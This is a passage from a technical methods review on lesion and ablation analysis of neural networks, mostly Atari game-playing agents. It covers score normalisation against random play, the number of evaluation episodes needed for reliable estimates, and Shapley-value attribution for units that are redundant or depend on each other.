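If removing a unit reduced an agent from these targets to random play in Breakout, Centipede and Pong, the damage would be total in all three games, so the unit's column should show equal shares. Instead, the shares would be 0.29, 0.11 and 0.60, making it look like a Pong unit with a minor role in Centipede. The Bowling row is stranger, because random play beats the target of 17. The two scores come from different experiments, possibly with different rules for ending an episode, but such a low target suggests that the agent had learned little about bowling.

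These games probably did not distort the published maps, which most likely cover a different set. In three games of that set, Crazy Climber, Seaquest and Demon Attack, random play earns between 0.6% and 6% of the target. An agent near its targets would therefore lose at least 94% of its score if it lost all its skill, and the games would be nearly comparable. A weak agent would lose a smaller share. If BA3C had scored 17,000 in Crazy Climber, a tenth of the target, falling to random play would have cut its score by only 37%. The choice of floor therefore matters most for BA3C, whose map Sharma and colleagues use as the contrast.

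### A signed measure with a better floor

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) met the same difficulty in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which introduced the Atari games as a test for learning agents. They first tried dividing each score by the random player's score. In Freeway, where a random player gets almost nothing, learned scores of 10 to 20 became thousands. The result also depended on where a game's scale started. Adding 21 to every Pong score, for example, would not change how anyone plays, but it would reduce the drop between the target and random play from 206% to 99%.

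Their general formula subtracts a lower reference score and divides by the distance between two references. Applied to ablation, with the intact agent as the upper reference and random play as the lower, it gives

$$r_{ij} = \frac{s_i - s_{ij}}{s_i - u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the random player's average score on task $i$. A value of 0 means that turning off the unit changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it wiped out the agent's whole advantage over random play. A negative value means that the agent did better without the unit. Adding a constant to every score in a game, or multiplying them all by the same factor, leaves $r_{ij}$ unchanged.

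If random play earns 100, 20 and 5 points in the three games of the earlier example, the four units separate.

| Unit | $r_{ij}$ in the three games |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.56, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0.56, 0, 0 |

These values need no further normalisation. A column's mean measures how much the agent depends on the unit overall, and its standard deviation measures how much that dependence varies between games. A unit that matters equally in every game has a high mean and a low standard deviation, while both are low for a unit that matters in none.

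$r_{ij}$ can exceed 1 because an agent can score less than a random player. This might happen if the agent loses an important unit and then presses the same button for the whole episode. Bellemare and colleagues' 37 baselines included players that always choose the same action, and an experimenter could report those players' scores as well.

The formula fails if the intact agent plays no better than random. An agent that scored 17 in Bowling would have a denominator of −6, and its gains and losses would swap signs. Such an agent has no measurable skill to lose in that game, so it is sensible to leave the game out for that agent and report the omission. A different floor would not have made BA3C's missing game usable.

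Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the difference between human and random scores, which doesn't depend on the agent. They compared pairs of agents across 26 games in a chart that uses one colour for gains, another for losses and a stronger tint for larger differences. The same design would suit an ablation map. In Centipede the average human scores 12,017, so an agent at the target of 3,300 that fell to random play would lose 12% of the human range but 100% of its own advantage over random play. Dividing by the agent's advantage is better for identifying the units that agent relies on, while the human range is better for comparing damage between agents. Human scores also work less well as a reference in some games. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the human average is only about two points above random play, so a change of one point counts as nearly half the range.

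### Reading the heat map

Within a column, the brightest cell marks the game whose score changed most relative to its score with the network intact. The brightness doesn't show whether that change was 80% or 0.8%, or whether the score rose or fell.

Comparing cells along a row is much riskier. Suppose turning off one unit cuts the Seaquest score by 60% and does not change the other five, while turning off another cuts all six scores by 60%. Both cause the same damage in Seaquest, but the first unit's Seaquest cell is 1 and the second's is 1/6. If turning off a third unit changes only the Seaquest score, by 1%, its Seaquest cell is also 1. Readers therefore cannot use the colours in a row to rank units by their importance to that game.

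A row that is bright across most units shows only that this game's score changes by a larger percentage than the others when the network is disrupted. It doesn't show that the network devotes much of its capacity to that game. The game may be unforgiving, for example because one mistake ends the episode, or the intact score may be so low that a few points are a large percentage of it. A bright row also dims the others. If a unit changes every score by 10%, each of six cells is 1/6. If the change in one game were 50% instead, the cells of the other five would fall to 1/10, even though their scores still changed by 10%. A row that is dim throughout may belong to a game in which the agent earns the same few points whatever happens. The exact ties that Lu and colleagues found in Freeway were not evidence of equal ability, because they occurred when neither policy in a pair ever reached the first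 reward.

An even column means that turning off the unit changed all the scores by similar percentages. The unit could be vital, useless, or helpful in some games and harmful in others. Even if it is vital, it may do different jobs in different games.

Sorting columns by variance always arranges them from even on the left to uneven on the right, even if they contain random numbers, so this gradient is not a finding. Agents can differ in how far along the uneven columns begin, but a plot of the sorted variances would show this more exactly than colours do. A column's position is only its rank within one map, so the fortieth column in UA4C's map and the fortieth in BA3C's have only that rank in common.

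Publishing the raw scores with the map would remove most of these ambiguities. Bellemare and colleagues printed full score tables in an appendix as well as normalised summaries. For an ablation study, the essential table gives the average score on each task with each unit turned off, plus a row for the intact network. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* has such a table for groups of units, with each value averaged over 200 test trials and the intact network's error in the last row. A table for 256 units and six games would be a small file.

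Readers also need random-play scores from the same version of each game, the number of episodes in each average and the spread of their scores, and a list of any games left out. If a score combines several measures, it helps to give each its own column. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* separately reports how often a network with silenced units completed a trial and how often its completed choices were correct. In an Atari game, episode length would similarly help distinguish an agent that loses points by dying early from one that survives without scoring.

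## How many episodes a trustworthy estimate needs

An agent's score varies from one episode to the next even when every unit is working. If an experimenter averages ten episodes with a unit on and ten with it off, a unit that does nothing will seem to change a typical Atari score by about 18%. Detecting a real change of 10% takes hundreds of episodes for each unit and game.

### Why scores vary with nothing ablated

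Because the agent draws its actions at random, two episodes that begin on the same screen soon differ. Experimenters often add randomness to the game as well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of taking the new one. Another common method is to start each episode with a random number of idle steps.

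Early deaths magnify these small differences, because an agent that dies early misses the points it would have earned later. Suppose an agent earns points at a steady rate and has the same small chance of dying at every step. The standard deviation of its score is about 100% of the mean with one life and still 50% with four.

Scores from real agents vary by similar amounts. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents from ten random seeds on each of five Atari games and had each agent play 100 times. The mean score was 209.3 in Breakout, with a standard error of 3.2, and 2,425.4 in Q\*bert, with a standard error of 53.8. If those errors come from all 1,000 games together, the standard deviation of a single game was 48% of the mean in Breakout and 70% in Q\*bert, though some of that spread could be differences between the ten agents. The Q\*bert scores fell into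 two clusters on either side of the mean, and few games scored close to it.

### How noise becomes apparent importance

Let $c$ be the standard deviation of one episode's score divided by its mean. With $n$ episodes for the ablated agent and $m$ for the intact one, the measured change for a unit that does nothing has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sigma_d = c\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}.$$

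For $c = 0.5$ and ten episodes on each side, $\sigma_d$ is 22%. The errors are as often positive as negative, so they would average out to zero in a signed change. But the turn-off analysis takes the absolute value before averaging, and the expected absolute value of a normally distributed error is $\sigma_d\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is 18% here. With the five episodes that Sharma and colleagues used in their routine evaluations, it would be 25%.

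Noise also hides which units matter. Over ten episodes with the unit on and ten with it off, a unit whose removal truly lowers the score by 10% shows an average absolute change of 20%, compared with 18% for a unit with no effect. Averaging over many units doesn't help, because taking the absolute value biases every unit's result upward.

Dividing each column by its sum then gives idle units a profile that reflects how noisy each game is. The standard deviations that Hausknecht and Stone report for their recurrent agent differ greatly between games. They don't say what the deviations were calculated over, but they evaluated the agent on ten episodes at a time. If the deviations describe single episodes, an idle unit would have the following expected changes in six of their games, based on ten episodes with the unit on and ten with it off.

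| Game | Standard deviation, % of mean | Expected change for an idle unit | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 10% | 3% | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 19% | 7% | 0.11 |
| Asteroids | 31% | 11% | 0.18 |
| Ms. Pacman | 32% | 11% | 0.19 |
| Beam Rider | 36% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Centipede | 45% | 16% | 0.26 |

On average, idle units would look almost five times as important for Centipede as for Bowling.

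Idle units can also look fairly task-agnostic. If all six games are equally noisy, an idle unit's column has an average variance of about 0.013, almost the same as the 0.014 for a unit that affects four of the six games equally. Even a network where no single unit matters could therefore produce a map full of apparently general features.

Any error in the intact score affects the estimates for all the units. Suppose the intact agent is lucky in its ten episodes of Seaquest and its average comes out 16% too high, which is one standard deviation. Turning off any idle unit then appears to lower the Seaquest score by about 14%, and the whole row becomes brighter. All 256 measurements depend on the same ten episodes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

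### The number of episodes

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. To detect a proportional change $\delta$ with equal numbers of intact and ablated episodes, each side needs

$$n = \frac{2c^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{\delta^2}$$

episodes, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For a 10% change, $c = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power, this gives $2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 / 0.01$, or about 390.

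That is enough for one unit in one game. A map of 256 units and six games has 1,536 cells, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ about 77 would look significant even if no unit had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false positive in the map to 5%. This raises the first $z$ value from 1.96 to 4.16 and the number of episodes required to about 1,250.

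| Episodes on each side | Expected change for an idle unit | Smallest change detected with 80% power | The same, corrected for 1,536 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 89% | 158% |
| 10 | 18% | 63% | 112% |
| 30 | 10% | 36% | 65% |
| 100 | 6% | 20% | 35% |
| 390 | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 2% | 6% | 10% |

These figures assume that the ablated agent's scores vary as much as the intact agent's. Scores usually vary less when an agent has lost nearly all its skill, so small samples detect total failures more reliably than the table suggests. Small samples still measure moderate effects poorly.

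Studies of other agents report similar requirements. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement on a benchmark and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. In *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, ten episodes leave an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points on a success rate near 50%. Averages over all its tasks are much more precise, but *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task, and a turn-off map consists entirely of single-task results.

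At about 1,000 steps per episode, the cost of a full map is easy to work out.

| Episodes per cell | Total episodes | Total steps | Compared with the 300 million training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15,000 | 15 million | 5% |
| 390 | 600,000 | 600 million | 2 times |
| 1,250 | 1.9 million | 1.9 billion | 6.4 times |

A step of play takes less compute than a step of training because the weights don't change, but the Atari study had to map four agents. Such precision is more practical with smaller networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, collected 512 samples for each lesioned element of a small Space Invaders network, and each sample was the average of 16 games.

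### Getting more from the same number of episodes

All 256 units are compared with the same intact episodes, so adding intact episodes improves every estimate. The most efficient split gives the intact agent $\sqrt{256} = 16$ times as many episodes as each ablated one. For a 10% change without correction, that means about 3,300 intact episodes per game and 210 per ablated unit. This split reduces the total from 600,000 episodes to 340,000 and makes the error that shifts whole rows small.

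Experimenters can also run more episodes on the noisier games. The number needed grows with the square of $c$, so a game as steady as Bowling in Hausknecht and Stone's results needs about 14 episodes per side to detect a 10% change, while one as variable as Q\*bert in Clary's needs about 770. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot-controlling agents, used this approach on 42 tasks, running the 23 most variable tasks four times each and the other 19 once. The overall score varied less over these 111 episodes than over the 126 episodes it took to run every task three times.

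Matched random seeds can save more. The experimenter starts an intact and an ablated episode from the same seed, so that both have the same starting conditions and random draws, and then averages the differences within pairs. Udit Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of that average as

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between paired scores. With equal standard deviations, the number of episodes needed falls by a factor of $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.9 would cut 390 episodes to 39. A correlation of zero saves nothing, and a negative one makes pairing worse than independent runs.

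Udit Sharma compared government policies with and without a universal basic income in an economic simulator, and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 for runs with the same seed. The seed also controlled training, and the correlations were probably high because training runs with the same seed settled into similar policies. Ablation compares two versions of one trained network, so its correlations must come from the episodes themselves. They may be much lower in Atari, because once the ablated agent takes a different action, the same random draws apply to a different situation. If turning off a unit changes the action on one step in a thousand, only 37% of 1,000-step episodes stay identical to the end.

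Pairing is still worth trying, because turning off a unit with no influence leaves the episode unchanged and gives a difference of exactly zero. Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control*, matched both the trials and the motor noise when they lesioned a two-arm robot controller. In Atari, a short pilot run could measure $\rho$ before the experimenter chooses the number of episodes.

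### Separating effects from chance

The most direct check is to build a map from an agent with nothing ablated. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) shows the kind of resampling this needs. From 50 recorded episodes of each of 54 task variants, it repeatedly drew six per variant and recalculated the overall score. The average was 34.59, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 30.65 to 38.51. For a turn-off map, the experimenter can record many intact episodes, use one group of ten for the intact score and treat 256 other groups as if each had one unit off. Normalising and sorting these sham columns gives the map that chance alone would produce, whatever the shape of the score distribution. If UA4C's map were no more even than its sham map, the evenness of UA4C's map would not be evidence of general features.

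Confidence intervals show how uncertain each cell's estimate is. A bootstrap interval is computed by repeatedly redrawing the recorded episodes with replacement and recalculating the result. The intact episodes should be redrawn once per round and shared by all the units, because otherwise the interval leaves out the error they have in common. The interval should be for the signed change, since an interval for the absolute change has the same upward bias as the estimate and will almost never include zero. Even for signed changes, small samples can make the intervals too narrow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that bootstrap intervals for a single game's mean need many more runs than intervals for an aggregate over games before they contain the true value about 95% of the time.

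Blüml and colleagues summarised 30 episodes per game and agent with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. This limits the influence of a few extreme scores, but it can hide the effect of a unit that matters only in rare situations. If turning off the unit causes an early death in one episode out of five, all those episodes may fall in the bottom quarter, which the interquartile mean ignores.

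When an experimenter picks units because their effects look extreme, those effects need to be measured again in new episodes. Even with a perfectly known intact score, the largest error among 256 idle units would typically be almost 50% with ten episodes each. Clary and colleagues describe the same bias in choosing the best of several trained agents. The winner's score is too high on average, and the choice favours agents with variable scores. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which trained controllers to balance a pole on a physical cart, recommends retesting the best candidates in a longer evaluation, because the best performer in a single run was not necessarily the best controller. For ablation, the first set of episodes can be used to select the units and a second set to estimate their effects.

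The Bonferroni correction is strict for a map used only to find candidates. Hausknecht and Stone used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when they compared two agents on nine games. This procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, so it usually detects more real effects than Bonferroni does.

More episodes improve the estimate for one trained network, but Sharma and colleagues' claim is about a training method, so testing it also takes several training runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) separates the variance of an average score into the parts due to training and to evaluation episodes. With ten training runs, going from ten to 100 episodes per run reduced the variance only slightly. *CRAX* (2026) trained every method 20 times on eight tasks and found that the 95% interval around the final score shrank from about ±90% of the mean with two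 training runs to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree. For turn-off maps, the comparison should be between whole trained networks, using a summary of each such as its average task-specificity score.

### Comparing action probabilities instead of scores

A cheaper outcome avoids most of the noise: the shift in action probabilities when the experimenter replays recorded observations to the ablated network. One measure of the shift is

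$$\mathrm{TV}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid t) - \pi_{-j}(a \mid t)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{-j}$ are the action probabilities of the intact and ablated networks at step $t$. If the probability of the first of two actions falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the shift is 0.20. An idle unit gives exactly zero, and each 1,000-step episode supplies 1,000 comparisons instead of one score, although neighbouring steps are not independent.

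Testing units on recorded episodes requires no new games. Ten episodes of each of six games contain about 60,000 steps, so testing 256 units takes about 15 million passes through the LSTM and output layer. Turning off an LSTM unit doesn't affect the image layers, so they need to process each screen only once.

However, the size of a shift doesn't determine how much the score changes, or in which direction. In a game where the fire button does nothing, moving probability from "left" to "left and fire" produces a large shift with no effect on the score. Ablating a unit that matters for one dodge in 1,000 steps may produce a tiny average shift and still make the agent lose a life. The recordings also contain only situations that the intact agent reached, so they can't show whether the ablated agent would recover from its own mistakes.

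The measure is more useful for choosing which units to test in real games. With 20 units selected this way, the map has 120 cells instead of 1,536, and detecting a 10% change after Bonferroni correction takes about 960 episodes per cell. That is about 115,000 ablated episodes, compared with 1.9 million for the full map. Also testing a few units chosen at random from those with small shifts would show whether the selection is missing units that matter.

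## Why ablating one unit at a time misjudges units that depend on each other

Turning off units one at a time can misjudge their importance, even when scores are measured perfectly. If two units can each do the same job, turning off either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both look useless. Finding such units requires turning off several at once, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

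### The one comparison a single ablation makes

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units, and let $v(S)$ be the average score on a task when only the units in $S$ are intact. Turning off unit $j$ alone measures

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\}),$$

which is the loss when every other unit still works. An experimenter could also turn off unit $j$ in a network where some other units are already off. Each of the other $n-1$ units can be on or off, so there are $2^{n-1}$ possible comparisons for unit $j$, and a single ablation makes one of them.

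*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) treats lesioning as a coalitional game. The units are the players, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the units in group $S$ are intact. By convention, the value of an empty group is zero, but an Atari agent with all its LSTM outputs set to zero may still score, because the constant terms in its output layer let it choose actions with the same probabilities on every screen. Subtracting that score from every $v(S)$ satisfies the convention.

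### Redundancy, synergy and restraint

Suppose a network scores 1 if it can do a task and 0 if it can't. The table shows three ways units $a$ and $b$ could depend on each other while the rest of the network stays intact.

| | Either unit suffices | Both are needed | $a$ restrains $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only $a$ on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with only $b$ on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
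| Score with both off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from turning off $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from turning off $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from turning off both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a network scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, and its success depends on two units. If either unit is enough (redundancy), ablating each one alone causes no loss, even though the network fails without both. If both units are needed (synergy), ablating each one alone causes a loss of 1, so the two losses add up to 2, twice the network's full score.

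Two units that feed the same LSTM output gate can be redundant or jointly necessary, depending on the gate's other inputs. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ each add 4 to the gate's input when on, and everything else adds −2. The gate's value is 0.998 with both units on, 0.88 with one off and 0.12 with both off, so either unit alone keeps it mostly open. If everything else adds −6 instead, the values are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, so the gate is mostly open only when both units are on, even though the weights from $a$ and $b$ are the same.

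Tests of pairs can also miss redundancy in larger groups. If any two of three units suffice, turning off one doesn't change the score, but turning off any two reduces it to 0. If any two of five suffice, even turning off any three has no effect.

Philosophers of causation have long discussed this problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the example of two children who each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw changes nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that neither rock was a cause. Mueller distinguishes this case from preemption, in which one cause keeps another from having an effect. In a network, for example, a backup unit might matter only when the main unit is off. If the backup compensates only partly, ablating single units identifies the main unit, and an experimenter can then leave it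 off and search for the backup. If two units do the same job simultaneously and either is enough, ablating single units identifies neither, so the experimenter doesn't know which unit to leave off first.

Redundancy can also make a general unit look specialised in the turn-off matrix. Suppose an agent uses unit $j$ in six games, but another unit can replace it in five of them. Turning off $j$ changes only the score in the sixth game, where it has no backup, so $j$ gets the highest possible variance even though the agent uses it in all six.

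The last column of the table shows a paradoxical case in which a second lesion restores what the first destroyed. For example, unit $b$ might push the agent towards doing nothing, while unit $a$ cancels the push. Turning off $a$ makes the agent freeze, and turning off $b$ as well lets it play again. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which damage to the visual cortex impairs vision and a second lesion elsewhere in the brain partly restores it. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a similar case in their small Space Invaders network. Someone who turned off only $a$ would correctly conclude that the intact network depends on it, but might wrongly infer that $a$ does part of the task itself.

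### The Shapley value

One way to use all the comparisons is to average them. Start with every unit off, turn the units on in a random order, and record how much the score changes when unit $j$ joins. The average over all $n!$ orders is the unit's Shapley value:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_j(R) \cup \{j\}) - v(P_j(R))\right],$$

where $P_j(R)$ is the set of units that come before $j$ in the order $R$. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings, and Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) applied it to lesions in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. It is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms, which Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) list in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*:

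- **Efficiency:** the values of all the units add up to $v(N)$, or to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ if the network scores something with every unit off.
- **Symmetry:** two units that add the same amount to every group have the same value.
- **Dummy player:** a unit that adds nothing to any group has a value of 0.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, a unit's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

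Additivity is convenient when an agent plays several games, because a unit's value for the average score is the average of its values for the separate games.

A unit's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, taken over every order in which the units can be added. If either of two units is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, the first one added makes the whole difference. Each unit comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of 1/2. If both units are needed, the second one added makes the whole difference, and each value is again 1/2. If any two of three units are enough, the second one added still makes the whole difference, but each unit comes second in only a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

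If $a$ restrains $b$, the score changes only when $b$ is added first. Adding $b$ lowers the score from 1 to 0, and adding $a$ then restores it to 1. The values are therefore 1/2 for $a$ and −1/2 for $b$, which correctly identifies $b$ as the source of the problem, even though turning off $b$ alone had no effect.

The Shapley value thus gives credit to redundant units that single ablation misses, but it cannot tell redundancy from synergy. Both pairs get 1/2 and 1/2, even though an engineer could delete one unit of a redundant pair at no cost and would destroy the network's performance by deleting one unit of a synergistic pair. The interaction term does separate them:

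$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between units $a$ and $b$ is the policy's performance with both units on, minus its performance with each one on alone, plus its performance with both off. It is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ if either unit suffices and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ if both are needed. It is also $+1$ if $a$ restrains $b$, so an experimenter needs the signs of the units' Shapley values to distinguish this case from the one where both are needed.

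In a larger network, the interaction between two units depends on which other units are on. Kaufman and colleagues average over these combinations. They take the Shapley value of the pair, treated as one unit, and subtract each unit's Shapley value when the other is off. This average can be zero even when the units depend on each other. For example, suppose a policy scores 1 when at least two of its three units are on and 0 otherwise. The interaction between $a$ and $b$ is then −1 with the third unit on and +1 with it off, which averages to 0. The interaction with all the other units intact is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

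### Averaging over damaged networks

When units are turned on in random order, each is equally likely to come at any position. In a network of 256 units, the single-ablation comparison, in which all other units are on, therefore gets only 1/256 of the total weight. Half the weight falls on comparisons with fewer than 128 other units on, a condition in which the trained network never operates.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection about a model's inputs. If one input is always the product of two others, some versions of the Shapley-value calculation still test the model on combinations where it isn't. The model's behaviour on those impossible inputs then affects the explanation of its behaviour on real ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of inputs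 should not count.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) partly avoids the problem by stopping early. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by removing filters one by one in random orders and holding each removed filter at its average output. The network was useless after they had removed about 10% of the filters, so they counted all later changes in that order as zero. The estimates therefore relied almost entirely on networks with at least 90% of their filters, and each order took about a tenth of the computation of a full run.

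Early stopping fails in the paradoxical case, however. When $a$ is removed first, the score falls to 0 and the procedure stops before removing $b$, which would restore the score. The estimate for $a$ is still 1/2, but the estimate for $b$ is 0 instead of −1/2. The shortcut misses the harmful unit because it is valid only if a failed network never recovers when more units are removed.

The objection is also weaker if training included similar damage. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second classifier with dropout, which turned off filters at random with probability one half. That network tolerated the removal of almost half its filters, starting with the least valuable, but removing the 30 most valuable still destroyed its performance.

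Another solution is to keep most of the network intact in every ablation. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) turned off random sets of 5% or 10% of the components in image classifiers. They then used linear regression to give each component a score, so that the sum of the scores of the components left on predicted the output. These scores predicted the effects of new random ablations better than single-ablation effects did, whatever fraction of components the new ablations removed.

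The same regression on the examples above gives a unit's average effect when each other unit is off 10% of the time.

| Case | Single losses | Shapley values | Average effects, others off 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two suffices | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Both are needed | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Any two of three suffice | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
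| $a$ restrains $b$ | 1, 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | 0.9, −0.1 |

Unlike the Shapley value, this average distinguishes redundancy from synergy. It also gives redundant units some credit, which single ablation does not, but the credit is so small that an experimenter needs precise scores to detect it.

### A share is not the same as necessity

Each unit in the redundant pair has a Shapley value of 1/2, yet the network can lose either one without damage. The value measures a unit's share of the credit, and that share also depends on how the experimenter divides the network into units. If the network needs only one of $a$, $b$ and $c$, each has a value of 1/3. If the experimenter then treats $b$ and $c$ as one unit, the value of $a$ rises to 1/2, although the network is the same. Kumar and colleagues make this point with a model that has two identical inputs.

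Positive and negative contributions can also cancel in a unit's Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input can have a value of 0 even though it is relevant to a model's prediction. To show that the Shapley value takes interactions into account, Ghorbani and Zou use the example of two units that help if both are on or both are off, and do harm if only one is on. But if the network scores 1 when the units help and 0 when they do harm, each unit's value is $\frac{1}{2}(-1 + 1) = 0$. Yet when both are on, turning off either one would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Reporting the interaction term, which is +2, would reveal the problem.

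In practice, ranking units by Shapley value can still find sets that a network needs. Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 74% to 38% when Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten filters with the highest values, and to 8% when they removed 20. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Shapley values also worked better than single ablation for finding the filters that matter for one class of image, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the most negative values from a network that identified gender from photographs raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

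### The cost of testing combinations

The table gives the cost for 256 units and six games, with ten episodes of 1,000 steps for every network and game.

| Networks tested | Number | Total steps compared with the 300 million training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every single ablation | 256 | 5% |
| Every pair | 32,640 | 6.5 times |
| 1,000 random orders | up to 256,000 | 51 times |
| Every set of three | 2,763,520 | 550 times |
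| Every subset | $2^{256}$, about $10^{77}$ | impossible |

Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a network of this size, but sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate. Zavaglia and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of eight brain regions from 100 random orders as from the full calculation. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports a correlation of 1 between values from 1,000 orders and values from 10,000. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to controllers with up to 100 units in simulated agents that search for food.

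Dixit's team worked with 256 units, the expert subnetworks of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Running 1,000 removal orders took them just under nine days on one graphics processor. Ghorbani and Zou needed 21 hours on 100 machines. They report about 45 million evaluations, but they also say they ran 3,000 orders and stopped most of them before removing 1,500 filters, which would give about 4.5 million.

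Noisy game scores also make Shapley values hard to estimate. Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 orders with one episode per network, and the standard deviation of a score is always half the intact mean. Each Shapley value then has a standard error of about 2% of the intact score. The values of the 256 units add up to no more than the intact score, so they average at most 0.4% of it, and only a few dominant units would stand out from the noise.

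An experimenter who only wants to find the most important units can avoid many runs by not measuring the others precisely. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 most important filters. They kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and took more samples only for filters whose interval contained the 100th-largest value. On a smaller classifier, this method needed only 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling and gave almost identical rankings.

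Researchers can also test selected pairs. Twenty units form only 190 pairs, but choosing the 20 units whose individual removal reduces performance most would exclude the redundant units that the test should find. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, found that interchangeable connections in GPT-2 small came almost exclusively from components with the same function. If recurrent agents are similar, it would be sensible to pair units that are active at the same moments.

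### When single ablations are enough

If the effects of units simply add up, then

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{j \in S} w_j,$$

and turning off unit $j$ costs $w_j$ whichever other units are on. The single loss equals the Shapley value, every interaction is zero, and testing combinations adds nothing.

Mueller thinks that causes in neural networks often add up in this way, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Chen and colleagues have since reported all three patterns in GPT-2 small. They sorted its connections into groups and removed one or two from each. In some groups, the second removal made the damage much worse, as expected if effects add up. In other groups, removing one connection did almost nothing, and in others still, it did as much damage as removing two.

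An experimenter can check whether the effects of units add up by turning off small random groups of units and comparing each group's loss with the sum of the losses from turning off its units one at a time. A larger joint loss suggests redundancy, and a smaller one suggests synergy or restraint. The groups must be small because the joint loss also falls below the sum when the agent has no skill left to lose. The check should use the same measure as the main experiment, since effects that add up in one measure may not add up in another. Shah and colleagues predicted differences between a classifier's logits, but effects that add up in logits may not add up in game points, because one wrong move can end an episode.

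Ablating one unit at a time is enough if the only question is whether the intact network depends on a given unit, as with unit 776 in the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied. If performance doesn't drop, this shows only that the rest of the network works as well without that unit, possibly because another unit does the same job.

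## Small systems in which every part was lesioned

In a small system, researchers can check the results of ablation against what the parts do. A network of ten neurons has only 1,024 combinations of intact and silenced neurons, and its designer already knows how it works. Researchers have lesioned every part of a hand-built network, of several evolved networks and of a simulated computer chip. Some of the "neurons" in these studies are network inputs or outputs rather than hidden units.

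### A network designed to be hard to analyse

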